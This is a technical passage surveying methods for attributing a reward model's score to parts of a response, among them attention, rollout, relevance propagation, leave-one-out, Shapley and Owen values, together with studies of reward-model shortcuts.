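Researchers had argued about reading attention this way well before ABC. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ran three tests, mainly on LSTMs with a single attention layer on top. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text word by word.

"Attention is not Explanation" first compares the ranking of words by attention with their rankings by gradients and by the effect of removing each word. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. On film reviews, agreement was about 0.44 with gradients and 0.34 with removal. On posts about hockey or baseball, agreement with gradients was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. When an encoder that processes each word separately replaced the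 LSTM, agreement with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.67. Mixing between words therefore seems to account for much of the disagreement, which may be worse in a transformer with dozens of layers of mixing.

Second, they shuffled the attention weights among the words and kept everything else fixed. The prediction often barely moved, even when the original weights had concentrated on a few words. Third, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the weights they found were almost completely different. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", the alternative highlighted "was", and the prediction was the same. But when a hospital note did indicate diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction.

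Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but objected to the others. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without using the network that normally computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of a second explanation does not make the first one false.

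In their own experiments, they tested whether these classifiers needed attention at all by forcing all the weights to be equal. This lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They concluded that the news data could not settle anything about attention, because the model didn't need it. They also retrained the classifiers from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary without being manipulated. The weights varied a lot on the diabetes notes without a diagnosis, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights look less remarkable.

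Next they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. On the diabetes notes, this model reached an F1 score of 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. So the LSTM's weights carried information about which words matter. They also trained complete models to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, though the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. On three of the four datasets, the simple model performed much worse with weights from these models than with the original weights.

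The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as one plausible account of a prediction, but they also warn against treating it as the only faithful one. A developer looking for shortcuts in a reward model needs a faithful explanation. For that purpose, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, there is no reason to prefer attention over gradients or word removal, which follow the whole computation from input to output. Gradients also take little compute, so saving compute is not much of a reason to use attention instead.

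Both sides studied networks with one attention layer, and a transformer depends on attention far more heavily. Still, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found a similar gap between attention and output in a language model told not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, attention to the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied.

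A developer could easily adapt Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test to a reward model by making only the last layer's attention weights equal and counting how many preference pairs the model still ranks correctly. If accuracy hardly drops, the weights that ABC uses can't matter much.

### Value norms, rollout and relevance propagation

The simplest way to correct for sinks, from Kobayashi and colleagues, is to replace the weight αⱼ with the length of the whole term, ‖αⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. In BERT, the marker that separates two pieces of text gets very large weights but contributes little, because its vectors are short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and close to zero for other tokens. But the length has no sign and does not depend on the reward head. Using αⱼ (w · f(xⱼ)) would fix both problems, but only for the direct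 path from that layer to the score.

Attention rollout accounts for the mixing of information between tokens across layers. Abnar and Zuidema average the attention weights over the heads in each layer, then average the result with the identity matrix, which represents the part of each state that the layer passes on unchanged. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives the weight from each input token to the final position, summed over all routes.

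For example, a two-layer model might read "Canberra", a full stop and an end marker. In the first layer, the full stop has a weight of 0.8 on "Canberra" and 0.2 on itself, and the end marker has all its weight on itself. In the second layer, the end marker has a weight of 0.1 on "Canberra" and 0.9 on the full stop. ABC would give "Canberra" 10 percent of the credit. With rollout, the direct route to "Canberra" has weight 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the route through the full stop has 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, for a total of 0.23. The full stop has 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. Excluding the end marker's share, rollout gives "Canberra" 46 percent of the credit.

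On the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the blanking test from 0.29 to 0.71. The gain was much smaller for a BERT-type sentiment classifier, where the correlation with gradients rose from 0.09 to 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours early tokens in causal models, where each position sees only what came before, and most reward models are causal. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on a causal model that reads images and text, and found large artefacts at the last two image patches rather than at early tokens. Rollout also does not depend on the output, so the politeness head and the accuracy head would still share one heat map.

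Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and passes it backward as relevance, with each layer dividing what it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Attention complicates this because it multiplies two computed quantities, the weights and the values. The rule from *XAI for Transformers* (2022), called CP-LRP, holds the weights fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead send half through the weights to the queries and keys. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that this amounts to gradient times input with modified derivatives in some layers, so it takes about as much compute as one backward pass.

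Splitting products in half has an odd consequence, which You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, demonstrate with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Computed as (2 × 3) × 4, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. Computed as 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. The attribution depends on the order of multiplication, which has no effect on the result. They also measured how well several methods matched the effect of masking each token in BERT sentiment classifiers:

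| Method | Correlation, single sentences (SST) | Correlation, full reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Ignoring how the model computed its attention weights thus worked better than tracing it, at least on single sentences. The low figures for integrated gradients are not necessarily errors, because that method splits credit between redundant words, while masking one word at a time does not. When You et al. removed tokens cumulatively in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on the sentences but worse on the reviews.

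Of these methods, only ABC has been tested directly on reward models, by Chan and colleagues and again by Cao and colleagues. The experiments above tested value norms on BERT and a translation system, and rollout on classifiers and a generative model. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies rollout to transformers that output a single number, as reward models do, but it presents rollout as a description of attention routes, not of how the hidden states change. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on large language models, including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, and found it more faithful than the alternatives.

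Relevance propagation looks the most promising of the three methods for reward models because it uses the reward head and can produce negative attributions. But like ABC, it divides up the raw score, which includes an offset that depends on the prompt. Subtracting the total scores of two responses to the same prompt removes this offset, but the attributions for individual words may still include some of it.

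## What do leave-one-out and Shapley scores measure?

The most direct way to measure a span's share of a score is to take the span out and score what is left. The leave-one-out score is the difference:

LOOᵢ = r(x, y) − r(x, y without span i).

A leave-one-out score is positive if the span raised the reward model's score and negative if it lowered it. The prompt's arbitrary offset cancels in the subtraction. The calculation needs only the reward model's scores, so it also works for a model available only through an API. It takes one forward pass per span, plus one for the intact response. The filler-token attribution that Wu and colleagues estimate from gradients is a leave-one-out score for a single token.

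The phrase "y without span i" is ambiguous because the reward model needs a text as input, and there are several ways to produce one that lacks the span.

### Ways to remove text

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats the choice of a removal convention as the first step in defining any explanation of this kind. For a response, the main options are these:

| Operation | Fluency | Length and position of later tokens |
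|---|---|---|
| Delete the span | Usually fine for a whole sentence, often broken for a word | Response gets shorter, later tokens move up |
| Replace it with blank spaces | Leaves a visible gap | Roughly unchanged, though many tokenizers merge runs of spaces |
| Replace each token with a padding, mask or unknown-word token | Broken | Unchanged |
| Block all attention to the span | The other tokens are computed as if it were missing | Usually unchanged |
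| Replace it with a neutral phrase | Fluent if the phrase fits | Roughly unchanged if the phrase is equally long |

Deleting a word or sentence can change the score for reasons unrelated to its meaning. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of removing "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves "This movie great". A reward model may well give that a lower score for its grammar, and then almost every word of a well-written sentence gets a positive attribution. Deletion also shortens the response. If the reward model favours longer responses, a sentence of pure padding gets a positive attribution for its length. Replacing the sentence with text of equal length mostly avoids this.

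Replacing a token with a special token keeps the input the same length but has other problems. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) recommends the unknown-word token and shows an example in which deleting a token disturbed the attention among the remaining tokens more than replacing it did. It advises against the mask token because a model trained to fill in masks may supply a word that fits the context.

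A neutral phrase has content too, so the result depends on which phrase the developer picks. Averaging over many replacements reduces that dependence, but the result then also depends on how the replacements are drawn. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes replacements drawn without regard to the remaining text from replacements that fit it. The two give the same values only if the features are independent, and the words of a response never are. In the toy response, a language model that filled the gap before "So Canberra is the city you want." would probably write that the capital is Canberra, which would restore the information the test was supposed to remove.

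In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing tokens from the input of BERT and RoBERTa text classifiers. They removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random, using the same tokens for each method, and measured the loss of accuracy. Blocking attention and inserting mask tokens reduced accuracy least. On short film-review excerpts, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. Averaging over replacements from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange a text is to the model, because a fluent replacement can be evidence for a different label. BERT and RoBERTa were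 also trained on mask tokens throughout pretraining, unlike most reward models.

Hase and colleagues' main objection to unfamiliar inputs applies directly to reward models. They imagine a BERT classifier that is trained on single words and then explained by replacing the word with a mask token. The training data contained no masks, so the classifier's output for one depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random seed, and every attribution is calculated from that output. Reward models have the same problem because annotators compare complete responses, so no preference pair determines the score of a response with missing tokens.

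To fix this, they added a copy of every training text with most of its tokens removed. This raised accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between operations, while accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average. The copies kept their original labels, which would be harder to justify for preference pairs, because a preferred response may no longer be the better one once its correct answer is removed.

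### Leave-one-out and reading order on the toy reward

The toy reward has none of these problems, because its table defines a score for every combination of spans. Deleting the opener lowers the score by 1 point, and deleting only the answer or only the restatement doesn't change it. The leave-one-out scores are therefore (1, 0, 0), the same as the gradients at the full response. Deleting both the answer and the restatement lowers the score by 4 points, so a developer can catch this kind of redundancy by testing larger spans, but has to guess which spans belong together.

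Leave-one-out scores can also sum to more than the reward. Suppose a different reward gives 4 points only when a response contains both a correct method and a correct result, so that r = 4bc. Deleting either one lowers the reward from 4 to 0, so each scores 4 and the two scores sum to 8.

Adding the spans one at a time in reading order makes the total come out right. The attribution of the t-th span is then a prefix difference:

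Aₜ = r(x, y₁ … yₜ) − r(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

In the toy example, the score goes from 0 to 1, then to 5, and stays at 5, so the attributions are (1, 4, 0). When we add them up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the score of the full response minus the score of the empty one.

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the differences between consecutive prefix scores as a dense reward. It gets all the prefix scores from one forward pass by applying the reward head at every token, and treats them as running evaluations that need no extra training. Nikulkov found that such running scores are close to chance halfway through a response, which suggests that they are not reliable evaluations without extra training.

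Assigning credit in reading order also gives all the credit for repeated information to its first appearance. In Li and colleagues' example, the question is whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The response begins with "Yes" and then repeats the claim as a full sentence, and "Yes" gets the largest reward. If the restatement came before the answer in the toy response, the restatement would get the 4 points. This is a reasonable way to reward a language model that writes from left to right, because each token's credit depends only on what came before it, but it describes the finished response poorly, since deleting "The capital is Canberra." does not lower the score.

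### Averaging over every order

Shapley values don't depend on a single order because they average each span's contribution over all six orders in which the three spans can be added. The opener adds 1 point in every order. The answer adds 4 points in the three orders where it comes before the restatement and nothing in the other three, so its average is 2. The restatement also averages 2, by symmetry, which gives Shapley values of (1, 2, 2).

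In general, let v(S) be the score of a response that contains only the spans in the set S. For n spans, the Shapley value of span i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other spans. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the spans in S come before span i: there are |S|! ways to arrange those and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the ones that come after. For the answer in the toy example, S can be empty, the opener, the restatement, or both. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the answer adds 4, 4, 0 and 0 points. The sum is 4/3 + 4/6 = 2.

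Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy the following four axioms. Efficiency is completeness with the empty response as the baseline. Symmetry gives two spans equal credit if they change the reward by the same amount when added to any set of other spans. The null player axiom gives zero to a span that never changes the reward. Linearity requires the attributions for the sum of two rewards to equal the sums of the attributions for each. Leave-one-out violates efficiency, and crediting spans as they are added in reading order violates symmetry.

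*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the same formula from a different set of conditions. One of them, consistency, is especially relevant to comparing reward models. It requires that if a span contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other spans are present, its attribution in the first model must not be lower.

All these results take v as given. Deleting absent spans gives a different v from padding them, and each v has its own unique Shapley values. The axioms do not help to choose between the two, and Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley attribution.

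*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a made-up example in which the full text "I like apples" scores 2.1 and each subset of its words has its own score. The table applies all three rules to these scores and to the toy reward.

| Rule | Toy reward (opener, answer, restatement) | "I like apples" (I, like, apples) |
|---|---|---|
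| Leave-one-out | 1, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 |
| Reading order | 1, 4, 0 | 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 |
| Shapley | 1, 2, 2 | 0.32, 0.62, 1.17 |

Leave-one-out and Shapley give almost the same scores for "I like apples" because each word adds a similar amount whichever other words are present. They give different scores for the toy reward because two of its spans are redundant with each other.

The leave-one-out score is the term of the Shapley sum where S contains every other span, and its weight is 1/n. In a response of ten sentences, 90 percent of the weight is on versions that lack at least one other sentence, so Shapley values are a poor guide to the effect of a single deletion. For example, the reward r = 4bc, which is nonzero only when both spans are present, gives each span a Shapley value of 2, and the toy reward gives the same values to the answer and its restatement. Deleting one of the two spans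 lowers r = 4bc by 4 points but leaves the toy reward unchanged.

### Why integrated gradients give the same result here

Integrated gradients also gave (1, 2, 2) on the toy reward, which we can explain by giving each span a random arrival time between 0 and 1. Every order of arrival is then equally likely, so a span's average contribution on arrival is its Shapley value. If the answer arrives at time α, the restatement is already there with probability α. The answer adds nothing in that case and 4 points otherwise, for an average of 4(1 − α).

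This is also the gradient for the answer at the point (α, α, α) on the straight path. The two match because the toy formula is linear in a, b and c separately, so setting a variable to α has the same effect as making its span present with probability α. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both average 4(1 − α) over α from 0 to 1, which gives 2.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values no longer match if the formula stops being linear in one of the variables. Replacing c with c² changed the integrated gradients to (1, 2.67, 1.33), although the score of every actual response stayed the same. The Shapley values stayed at (1, 2, 2) because they depend only on versions in which each span is either fully present or fully absent. Neural reward models are not linear in each variable, so the two methods will generally give different results for them.

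### Estimating the values by regression

A response with 20 spans has more than a million versions, far too many to score one by one. LIME, an explanation method from 2016, scores only a sample of them and fits a linear model to the results:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if span i is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit minimises the sum of π(z) · [r(z) − g(z)]² over the sampled versions, usually with a penalty that keeps the model simple. The weight π(z) is larger for versions closer to the intact response.

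LIME's scores depend heavily on how fast the weight falls off. If nearly all the weight is on the full toy response and the three versions that lack one span, the fit gives (1, 0, 0) with φ₀ = 4, which matches the leave-one-out scores. If all eight versions count equally, the fit gives (1, 2, 2) with φ₀ = 1, which predicts a score of 6 for the full response instead of its actual score of 5.

Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make this regression return Shapley values, and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP. For a version with s of the n spans present,

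π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s spans from n. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or n, which forces the model to match the empty and the full response exactly. With three spans, the other six versions all have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit for the toy reward is (1, 2, 2) with φ₀ = 0. With ten spans, a version that contains one span or lacks one has 70 times the weight of a version that contains five.

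Koo and colleagues apply both LIME and SHAP to reward models. Their appendix prints the regression with the weight from the Shapley formula instead of this kernel. The two are not interchangeable, and the printed one is undefined for the full response.

### The game in SCAR

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and divide what they earn. SCAR, Cao and colleagues' method, treats a response as such a game and uses each player's share as a dense reward. The players are single tokens in very short responses, phrases in medium-length ones and sentences in long ones. A parser finds the phrases by building a syntax tree. To score a coalition, Cao and colleagues leave its members in place and fill the other positions with blank spaces. They use blanks because these take less computation than the method they consider ideal, which is to have the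 language model rewrite the missing parts many times and average the scores.

In the film-review example from the previous section, SCAR gives "moving" +4.0 and assigns negative credit to all four words of "disturbing to sit through", which ABC could not do. The largest negative value falls on "sit" (−1.8) rather than "disturbing" (−0.5). This might reflect how the classifier combines the words or how it reacts to a sentence full of gaps, but we can't tell which from the attributions alone.

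Even with phrases as players, there are too many coalitions to score, so Cao and colleagues use Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players that belong to groups. To divide credit within one group, they include or exclude every other group as a whole. They also nest the groups in a hierarchy, which reduces the number of evaluations from exponential to quadratic in the number of players.

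Owen values can differ from Shapley values, although Koo and colleagues, who also use Owen values, state that the two are provably equal. Suppose a response names the capital in three sentences, and any one of them earns the full 4 points. The Shapley values are 1.33 each. Now put the second and third sentences in one group. The first sentence comes before the group in half of the orderings, so its Owen value is 2, and the other two sentences get 1 each. Paragraph breaks or the shape of a parse tree can therefore change the attributions even if they don't affect the reward model's score.

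*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) restates SCAR with an explicit formula for the Owen value, but the formula omits the division within each group. In this example, it would give each sentence 2 points, for a total of 6. The omission looks like a mistake in the formula, because the accompanying description includes that step.

In *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, Nath, Garakani and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation further by scoring only coalitions of neighbouring segments, with everything else deleted. They call the result an Owen value, but it is a plain average over neighbouring coalitions and lacks the usual guarantees. On the toy reward it gives (1, 2.67, 1.33), counting the empty coalition. The answer gets more than the restatement only because it is in the middle, where fewer of the allowed coalitions already contain the restatement.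 For r = abc, which pays one point when all three spans are present, the attributions sum to only two thirds.

Nath and colleagues designed the method for product search, where a fragment such as "blue midi dress" is a good query. They object that SCAR needs a reward model that can score partial responses, which standard preference-trained models can't do reliably. Cao and colleagues list the same assumption as a limitation and say it may fail for rule-based rewards that check only a final answer.

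### What is an empty response worth?

In SCAR, Cao and colleagues also assume that the empty coalition has a value of 0, and they define v(S) as the reward model's score for every other coalition S. Adding a constant to all of a preference-trained model's scores therefore changes the attributions, even though it changes no preference.

After the shift, v(S) is higher by k for every nonempty coalition S, while the empty coalition stays at 0. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) therefore grows by k when S is empty and otherwise stays the same. The empty set has weight 0! (N − 1)! / N! = 1/N in the Shapley formula, so each of the N attributions increases by k/N.

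Adding 7 to the toy scores changes the attributions from (1, 2, 2) to (3.33, 4.33, 4.33). Subtracting 6 instead changes them to (−1, 0, 0), which makes "Great question!" look harmful and the correct answer look worthless. All the spans move by the same amount, so their order stays the same, but their signs depend on the offset. The offset also distorts comparisons between responses of different lengths. A shift of 6 moves each sentence of a two-sentence response by 3 points and each sentence of a ten-sentence response by 0.6.

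The repair is to subtract the empty response's real score:

v(S) = r(x, y_S) − r(x, y_∅),

where y_S is the response with only the spans in S left in, and y_∅ is the response with every span blanked out. The empty coalition then has a value of 0 by construction. Any constant k or prompt offset c(x) cancels. The toy attributions are (1, 2, 2) again whatever the shift, and the only extra cost is one forward pass. The attributions now sum to r(x, y) − r(x, y_∅) instead of the raw score.

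Prefix differences have this property because they start from the score of the empty response. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, also has it because it keeps the empty score separate as φ₀. Cao and colleagues compute their values with the SHAP package. If their code follows that definition, it already makes the correction, and only their equations need it.

Koo and colleagues bring the offset back at a later step. They use a softmax to turn the token attributions into positive shares, then multiply the shares by the raw score. For the toy reward, the shares are 16, 42 and 42 percent. If the scores are 6 points lower, the full response scores −1 and the credits are −0.16, −0.42 and −0.42, so the two sentences that name the capital get the most blame. This is the same fault as in ABC, even though the Shapley values that went into the softmax were correct.

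Subtracting the empty score removes the arbitrary offset, but r(x, y_∅) is still the score of a row of blanks, an input that no preference pair covered. If that score is 2 points too low, the Shapley value of each sentence in a ten-sentence response rises by 0.2 points. A value close to zero could therefore have the wrong sign. Leave-one-out scores avoid this error because they never use the empty response.

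## What have these methods found in reward models?

Researchers have produced more methods for attributing a reward model's score than findings about what drives it. Most papers that compute word-level attributions of rewards use them for training, and their examples mainly illustrate a method. Cao and colleagues show a single response, a film review, and Koo and colleagues made up the scores for their example, "I like apples". The main findings come from essay scorers, tests that remove large parts of the input, one-token responses, and the internal features of one fairly weak reward model.

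### Essay scorers

An automatic essay scorer, like a reward model, reads a text and returns one number. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (Parekh, Singla et al., 2020) applies integrated gradients to two of these scorers, SkipFlow and a memory network called MANN. Both learn to reproduce human raters' marks from a dataset of about 13,000 high-school essays. Their scores therefore have no arbitrary offset, unlike those of preference-trained reward models. A baseline of zero vectors also makes some sense, because an empty essay should get no marks.

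In the example essay, SkipFlow's attributions stop after roughly the first 30 percent of the text. MANN's cover the whole essay, but the largest tend to fall on words like "is", "about" and "my" rather than on words about the topic. On a story-writing task marked out of 30, deleting the 20 percent of words with the lowest attributions lowered the marks by only about 1 percent of the range. In earlier work, deleting a similar share of words at random had lowered them by 20 percent, so the attributions did identify words that had little effect on the marks. On average, 31 percent of an essay's words were enough to get within one point of the original mark for SkipFlow, and 51 percent for MANN. Shuffling the sentences changed SkipFlow's marks by 10 percent and MANN's by 2 percent.

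The title refers to another test, which added false statements such as "the world is flat" to 100 essays per task. About 70 percent of the false statement's words were among the essay's top 20 percent by attribution when the statement came first, and about 30 percent when it came last. Random attributions would give 20 percent, so 30 percent is not far above chance, and much of the 70 percent may reflect the statement's position. The test did not include a comparison with true statements inserted in the same places.

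Parekh and colleagues also conclude that false statements raise the score, but they show only one essay as evidence. Adding a false statement to it raised SkipFlow's score from 24 to 25 out of 30 but left MANN's at 18. MANN still gave the statement positive attributions. Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so a new sentence can get positive attributions while those of the existing words fall. A green sentence on a heat map is therefore not evidence that adding it raised the score.

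### Cutting the input of mathematical reward models

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed much larger pieces of text. They studied mathematics reward models of two kinds: outcome reward models, which score only complete solutions, and process reward models, which score every step and for which they used the last step's score. These models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so their scores have no arbitrary offset that could change when the question is removed.

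One study sampled 32 solutions per question and rescored each one without the question, without the first half of the steps, without the second half, or with only the final answer. Removing the question generally changed the score least, and keeping only the final answer changed it most. The study reports these changes only as histograms, for one small reward model.

The exact numbers they give are for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table shows the percentage of correct picks, averaged over four benchmarks.

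| What the reward model reads | Skywork 1.5B, process (N = 16) | Llama 8B, outcome (N = 8) | Llama 8B, process (N = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Wrong question attached | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

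Without the question, the Skywork model lost 0.4 of the 2.1 points it had gained from selection. The Llama outcome model lost 3.0 of its 10.4 points, as much as it lost without the first half of the solution. Xu and colleagues describe the effect of removing the question as minor, which is fair for the Skywork model but less so for the Llama model.

They conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent rather than whether it solves the problem. But the last row shows that the Llama models do use the question, because attaching the wrong question made their picks slightly worse than no selection at all. A simpler explanation for the small effect of removing the question is that a worked solution usually repeats its numbers and makes clear what it is solving for, so much of the question can be recovered from the solution. Redundancy caused the same problem in the toy reward,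 where deleting either statement of the answer left the score unchanged.

Changing the numbers in the question changed scores the most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A good reward model should behave this way, since a correct solution to the old question is usually wrong for the new one. The experiment shows that these models need the reasoning and can't score a bare final answer the same way, but it doesn't show that they fail to understand the question.

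### Scoring every one-token response

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score single-token responses to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a complete response, so nothing had to be removed. There were about 256,000 responses for each model built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for each built on Meta's Llama 3.

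Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The Gemma-based one put "LOVE" first, with a score of 4.56, and ranked slurs and words for violence last. The Llama-based one put "freedom" first and gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "blacks" for the Gemma model and "homosexuals" for the Llama model. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of the training data.

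Common words also tended to score higher. The relationship was significant in eight of the ten models for the "greatest" question, ten for "best" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of this. Controlling for each word's sentiment changed the counts to five, two and eight, so the preference for common words looks fairly solid for the negative question but much weaker for the positive ones.

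When responses are one token long, the difference between the scores of "love" and "freedom" is due entirely to the choice of token, because no other response token can contribute to the difference or make that token redundant. The method also doesn't need to divide the score among tokens or use gradients, blended embeddings or an artificial baseline.

However, this method measures each token only on its own. If we score each span of the toy reward as a complete response, the opener gets 1 point, the answer 4 and the restatement 4. These add up to 9, although the full response scores only 5. In a 400-token response, a token's stand-alone effect gets only 1/400 of the weight in its Shapley value. The rank of "love" as a one-word response is therefore very weak evidence of its effect within a long response.

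Combinations of tokens matter a lot even in very short responses. Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring responses by using gradients to guide token swaps, and found that the Gemma model gave 9.45 to the three-token response "** LIFE." (the asterisks are a formatting mark). No single token scored above 4.56, so adding the asterisks and the full stop to "LIFE" must have raised its score by at least 4.89 points. The longer responses they found share some patterns with the single tokens, but come from a handful of searches on one model.

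### Removing features from a preference model

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) looked for shortcuts inside a reward model, also called a preference model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as repeated text. Riggs and Brinkmann trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on each of six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters.

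They then took the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest reward gaps from a dataset of about 155,000. Removing every feature one at a time would have taken too long, so they first estimated each feature's effect on the score using integrated gradients with only four steps. They kept the 300 features with the largest estimates, removed each in turn, and measured the actual change in score. The gradient estimates only determined which features to test, so an error could lead them to miss an important feature but could not create a false effect.

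One feature responded to "I don't know". Removing this feature raised the score of one preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features lowered the score for repeated text and for parts of web addresses. Others raised it for "Thank you" followed by "No problem!", or for admitting a mistake and telling the user they were right.

To check these interpretations, they wrote short test responses. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to "France's capital is Paris." raised its score, although it adds nothing to the answer. If the features fully explained the increase, removing them should have brought the score back down to the plain answer's score. Removing four related features lowered it, but brought it all the way down in only two of the versions they tried. A gap also remained for web addresses after they removed the five strongest web-address features, and for repeated text after they removed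 several features. They found no text edit that worked for the features that seemed to respond to films and famous people.

Editing the text changes the score, so the shortcuts are real in that sense, but the features account for only part of the change. Other features or layers may account for the rest, and the added text may also change something else, such as punctuation. These are also effects of internal features, not of words.

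The evidence is also narrow. Most of it consists of individual examples under 100 tokens long, apart from a test of repeated text that averaged over five questions and several paraphrases. The reward model was also weak at separating preferred from rejected responses. One commenter asked whether the method works better than reading high-scoring responses, guessing what they have in common and testing the guess. The study did not compare the two.

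Another commenter counted strings in the preference data. In pairs where only one response contained "https://", that response was rejected 940 times and preferred 199 times. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. The model could have learned to penalize web addresses from this imbalance, but a rule against them would be wrong in about 17 percent of those pairs, and a rule against "I don't know" would be wrong in about 42 percent. The features alone don't show whether the model applies such a rule in all these cases or has learned some of the exceptions.

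*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds sparse autoencoder features into the reward model itself. A language model describes each feature based on texts that activate it, for example as structured calculation or ethical considerations. The paper classes features as positive or negative according to whether they correlate with human preferences. This makes the features easier to browse, but a correlation doesn't establish what would happen if a writer added or removed the corresponding text.

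### From heat maps to a claim about a shortcut

A heat map that colours "Great question!" green is evidence about one response, so a developer has to pool attributions over many responses before claiming that the reward model has a shortcut.

One-token scores are the easiest case. The contrast between "love" and "freedom" could have been an accident of two words and one prompt. To test this, Christian, Thompson and colleagues used 54 versions of the prompt and 263 words that experts had classed as about personal achievement or relationships (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026). They compared the median rank of each class, which is unaffected by the ten models' different offsets and scales. Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher, with a medium effect size. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked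 for the worst thing. They then trained new reward models from both base models with identical data and settings. The difference appeared again and took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to mostly disappear, which is good evidence that it comes from the base model.

Words in longer texts need more care. The obvious method is to average a word's attributions over all its occurrences:

Āₜ = (1/cₜ) Σ A,

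where cₜ is the number of times word t occurs and the sum runs over its attribution at each occurrence. A word that occurs once can get an extreme average by luck. Adding up instead of averaging has the opposite problem, because a very common word can collect a large total from tiny attributions. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) shows how much the rule matters for classifiers that detect spam reviews. One rule selected words like "my" and "the", averaging selected rare words like "mouths" and "files", and a third, more balanced rule selected words like "wonderful" and "broke".

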